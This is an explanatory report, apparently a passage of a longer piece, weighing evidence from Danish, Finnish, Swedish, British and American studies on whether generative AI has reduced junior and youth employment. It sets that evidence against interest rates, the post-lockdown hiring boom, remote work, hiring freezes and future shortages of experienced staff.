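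As in the United States, early-career employment fell in several of these occupations. Early-career workers' share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, but it fell about as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. Within the margin of error, the share could have fallen by at most an extra third of a point at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged them. Across all workplaces, that would be at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

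This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it, or that AI use reduced hiring even where employers did nothing to promote it. About 40% of workers in those workplaces had used chatbots at work, so the study compares more AI use with less rather than with none.

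*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeated the American analysis with Finnish tax records for about 1.3 million private-sector employees, up to September 2025. Employment among people aged 26 to 30 fell by similar amounts in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Within the same firms, young people's employment in exposed jobs, if anything, rose slightly. The number of employees aged 50 and over grew by nearly 20% in three years.

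The Finnish result matters because a downturn sharply raised youth unemployment there, apparently with no visible contribution from AI. But the tax records cover only people in work, so they cannot show which jobs the unemployed would otherwise have found.

Sweden's results are closer to the American ones. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, compared jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same employer, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of an employer's staff equally. By the first half of 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations, relative to the others, had fallen by 5.5% among people aged 22 to 25 and by 4.9% among those aged 26 to 30, but had risen by 1.3% among the over-50s. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the effect was about twice as large for young women as for young men.

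The Swedish finding is weaker because exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, although for people in their twenties the trend had been in the opposite direction. Swedish law also favours long-serving staff, so young workers would have lost most even if firms had shrunk their exposed departments for reasons other than AI.

The Swedish effect is small compared with the country's youth unemployment rate of 23%. Only 13% of the young people who started work in 2023 were in the most exposed quarter of occupations. If that share holds for all young workers, a 5.5% loss in those occupations is about 0.7% of all young workers' jobs.

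Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared British firms by how exposed their staff's work is to generative AI. He found that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, and were 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new posts, according to *Generative AI* (2026) on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* adds that the 4.5% applies to firms with the maximum exposure, 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Differences between more typical firms were much smaller. Kauhanen and Rouvinen give his estimate as 0.4% fewer junior positions for each standard deviation of exposure.

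Klein Teeselink found that in low-wage industries, firms more and less exposed to AI behaved alike, as he explains in socialscience.international's *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. This helps to rule out higher payroll taxes and minimum wages as the explanation for cuts to junior jobs in Britain. Those increases have put particular pressure on shops and restaurants, but they would not make employers of well-paid office workers hire fewer juniors.

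Bank Underground also cites Henseke and colleagues, who estimate that by mid-2025 British job adverts in occupations exposed to AI were 5.5% below the level they would have reached if earlier trends had continued. If those trends include the hiring boom that followed the lockdowns, adverts would have fallen below that level even without AI.

| | Estimate for | Groups compared | Result for young or junior workers |
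|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall |
| Britain | Mid-2024 | Firms with more and less exposed staff | Up to 4.5% fewer staff, nearly all junior |
| Sweden | Early 2025 | More and less exposed jobs at the same employer | 5.5% fewer |
| Finland | September 2025 | More and less exposed occupations | No difference |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | No difference |

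The results for Sweden and Finland are hard to reconcile, because the two countries are similar and both studies used nearly complete records. The Finnish study left out the public sector, and the Swedish one used a different exposure score, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report that a study of Germany by Storm and colleagues found no meaningful job losses on average, though people without deep knowledge of their field, often juniors, faced a higher risk than experts.

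### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive credit makes firms postpone hiring. Sweden's timing helps separate the two effects because the Riksbank, its central bank, first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues used 4.6 million job adverts to see when occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind others.

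Adverts in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others between the interest rate rise and ChatGPT's release, and by about another 6% afterwards, though the later fall could be due to chance. This timing does not fully separate the effects of interest rates and AI, because higher rates can take a year or more to affect hiring, so some of their effect would have come after ChatGPT's release. A larger share of the decline also comes in the later period when exposure is measured with another score.

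Junior employment fell later than job adverts did. The employment gap between exposed and other jobs for young Swedes widened fastest in 2024 and 2025, and the Riksbank started cutting interest rates in May 2024. Interest rates are therefore a poor explanation for the loss of junior jobs, although they explain the earlier drop in adverts well. In the American data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap.

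Technology firms and consultancies also hired more people than usual after the lockdowns. An employer that needs 100 recruits a year but takes on 130 for two years can manage with 70 for the next two. After that, hiring should return to 100. If it stays at 70, the earlier boom no longer explains the shortfall.

By this test, the boom accounts for less than half of the American decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 percentage points in early 2020 and has since fallen by 30 points, the first 13 of which only returned it to its 2018–19 level.

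The case for a correction is stronger in the euro area. Employment in ICT, finance and professional services together ran ahead of output for two years and turned weak only in mid-2024, so by early 2026 the weak period had lasted about as long as the strong one. Most of these industries have since recovered, as expected after a correction. If the number of young workers in ICT is still falling in 2027, the hiring of 2022 is unlikely to be the reason.

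### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work, more than AI, explains why juniors now get a smaller share of new jobs. People who learn a job by watching colleagues learn less when those colleagues are at home. Supervising beginners remotely also takes more of a manager's time, so a firm that has moved to remote work may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

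Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, up to 2025. Considered alone, high AI exposure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of hires, relative to occupations with low exposure. Suitability for remote work predicts a similar fall when it is considered alone. When they included both measures together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared.

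The two are difficult to separate because they affect largely the same occupations.

| | Mostly suitable for remote work | Mostly unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AI exposure | Software developers, technical writers | Bank tellers, receptionists |
| Lower AI exposure | Lawyers, family therapists | Electricians, construction labourers |

If remote work is the cause, young lawyers should have trouble finding jobs and young bank tellers should not. If AI is the cause, the reverse should be true. Developers and electricians can't help distinguish the two theories, because both theories make the same prediction for each occupation. The test therefore depends on the relatively few occupations that score high on remote work and low on AI exposure, or the reverse.

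Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs whether or not people could do them from home, and adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only from about 18 to 15 points. In Sweden, the extra fall in adverts after ChatGPT occurred only in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, where it was about 21%, so remote work is very unlikely to have caused it.

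Differences in data may explain part of the conflict. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and classify jobs by seniority, while the payroll study uses employers' records and groups workers by age. But one of Lambert and Schindler's results does not depend on exposure scores. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations. Remote work probably caused some of the fall in junior hiring, at least in the English-speaking countries they studied.

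What employers could do about it depends on which explanation is right. A firm that finds remote beginners hard to train can bring them into the office at modest cost. Lambert and Schindler cite an experiment in which even one office day a month raised productivity compared with fully remote work.

### When firms neither hire nor dismiss

Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes a "low-hire, low-fire dynamic" in which firms keep their staff and freeze recruitment (reported in Mehta, 2026, *Europe's youth job crisis risks creating a talent-pipeline problem*). As with labour hoarding, this protects people who already have jobs but leaves few openings for beginners.

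A hiring freeze can look like an effect of AI even if it hits every occupation equally. Suppose that builders start work at 18 and programmers at 22, and that each occupation has 400 workers aged 22 to 25, 100 of each age. Neither occupation then hires anyone for a year.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Builders | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 400 |
| Turn 26 during the year | −100 | −100 |
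| Turn 22 and already work there | +100 | 0 |
| After one year | 400 | 300 |

Programming, which is more exposed to AI than construction, has lost a quarter of its young workers, while construction has lost none. Comparing jobs at the same employer would not remove this effect.

AI-exposed jobs that people enter straight from school can show whether the freeze alone is responsible. If it were, these jobs should do no worse than unexposed ones. In the American data they do worse, including among workers aged 18 to 21, so the freeze isn't the whole explanation there. The Swedish study is more open to the objection that the freeze explains its results, since Swedish graduates are at least 22 when they finish a degree.

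### What studies that end in 2025 can miss

The Danish records end in December 2024 and the Swedish ones in mid-2025. At that time, most workers used AI as a chatbot that answered questions or drafted a page. By 2026, firms could also use agents, whose work is much closer to a junior employee's because they carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision.

The size of the effect in Sweden depends on when the data end. For people aged 22 to 25, it averages only about 1% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, but 5.5% in the last half-year of data. A study that stopped at the end of 2023 would have found very little effect.

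In the American series, which runs to June 2026, the shortfall has so far kept growing at much the same pace. It reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% eleven months later. It grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year in the first period and 4.4 in the second, so better models had not made it grow faster by the summer of 2026.

Generative AI may yet affect entry-level hiring in Europe, because adoption and recruitment both take time. Lane reports that the share of euro area employees who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, but that only 7% of firms used it significantly. European Central Bank surveys find that firms' use of AI has had no overall effect on employment so far. In the bank's regular talks with very large companies, however, managers name AI as one of the main reasons for their subdued hiring plans. These plans concern future hiring,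 so they don't contradict the survey findings. Many employers set their intake of graduates and apprentices a year ahead, so an AI agent that became useful in spring 2026 may not affect the number of starters until autumn 2027.

Older exposure scores may also miss the effects of newer AI. Developers increasingly improve AI through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives a score for each attempt. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing* describes an index by Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei that rates jobs by how well AI could learn them this way. It suggests that the next wave of AI could affect a very different group of workers.

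That would distort the usual comparison between exposed jobs and the rest. Suppose employment has fallen by 10% in the jobs classed as exposed and grown by 10% in the rest, which puts the exposed jobs 18% behind. If AI then eliminates the growth in the rest, the measured gap shrinks to 10%, even though young people have lost more jobs.

### Who replaces the people who retire

Employers hire beginners partly for the work they do now and partly because some will become experienced staff. AI can reduce the value of beginners' work without changing the need for experienced staff.

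Suppose a trainee costs a firm €30,000 a year for three years and does work worth €26,000 a year, so the firm loses €12,000. A trainee who stays is worth €20,000 more to the firm than an outside recruit, because they already know the firm. If three quarters of trainees stay, the expected gain is €15,000, so training pays. If AI can now do much of the routine work, the trainee's work may be worth only €20,000 a year. The loss then rises to €30,000, and the firm stops training, even if it will need just as many experienced workers in future.

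If many firms do this, experienced workers become scarcer. Once the value of having trained someone rises from €20,000 to €40,000, training breaks even again. The shortage would eventually correct itself, but new trainees would need years to fill the gap.

In a hypothetical European occupation with 1,000 experienced workers, 40 retire each year. Firms take on 50 trainees a year, of whom 10 drop out and 40 become experienced after five years. If firms take on only 40 trainees a year from 2024 to 2028 and the same share drop out, 32 from each year's intake become experienced.

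| | Normal intake | Intake cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees starting each year, 2024–28 | 50 | 40 |
| Newly experienced workers each year, 2029–33 | 40 | 32 |
| Retirements each year, 2029–33 | 40 | 40 |
| Experienced workers at the end of 2033 | 1,000 | 960 |

Nobody notices a shortage before 2029, when Germany's retirement wave will be near its peak. If retirements rise to 50 a year at the same time, the number of experienced workers falls to 910.

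AI might make up for some of the missing workers. To replace the lost output, 960 workers would each have to produce about 4% more, and 910 workers about 10% more. This is possible, because software good enough to do a beginner's work probably helps experienced staff as well. But in an economic model by Enrique Ide, which Kauhanen and Rouvinen summarise, AI makes senior workers more productive only at first. Fewer novices learn the practical skills that people pick up only on the job, and growth later slows.

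The Danish study gives one reason to think chatbots could help people learn faster. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially in IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employees. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers access to knowledge they would otherwise lack. But people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so the extra earnings do not show that the chatbot helped.

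Some companies have already reduced their intake. Bayer's head of talent told Mehta that the German drug maker still runs graduate and apprenticeship schemes, but "not to the same degree". He said the numbers vary with the company's needs and the schemes remain central to how it develops staff.

Young people may also be choosing to avoid some occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe a study by Goller and colleagues, which found that young people in Switzerland searched much less for apprenticeships requiring strong language and thinking skills after ChatGPT appeared. Firms signed as many contracts as before, but the quality of applicants for commercial apprenticeships fell.

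Such a shift could ease the shortages that Europe's employers report most often. A school-leaver who trains as an electrician instead of an office clerk chooses a field with too few workers over one with too many. But professions such as software development and accountancy, which also need experienced people to replace retirees, would have fewer candidates to train.
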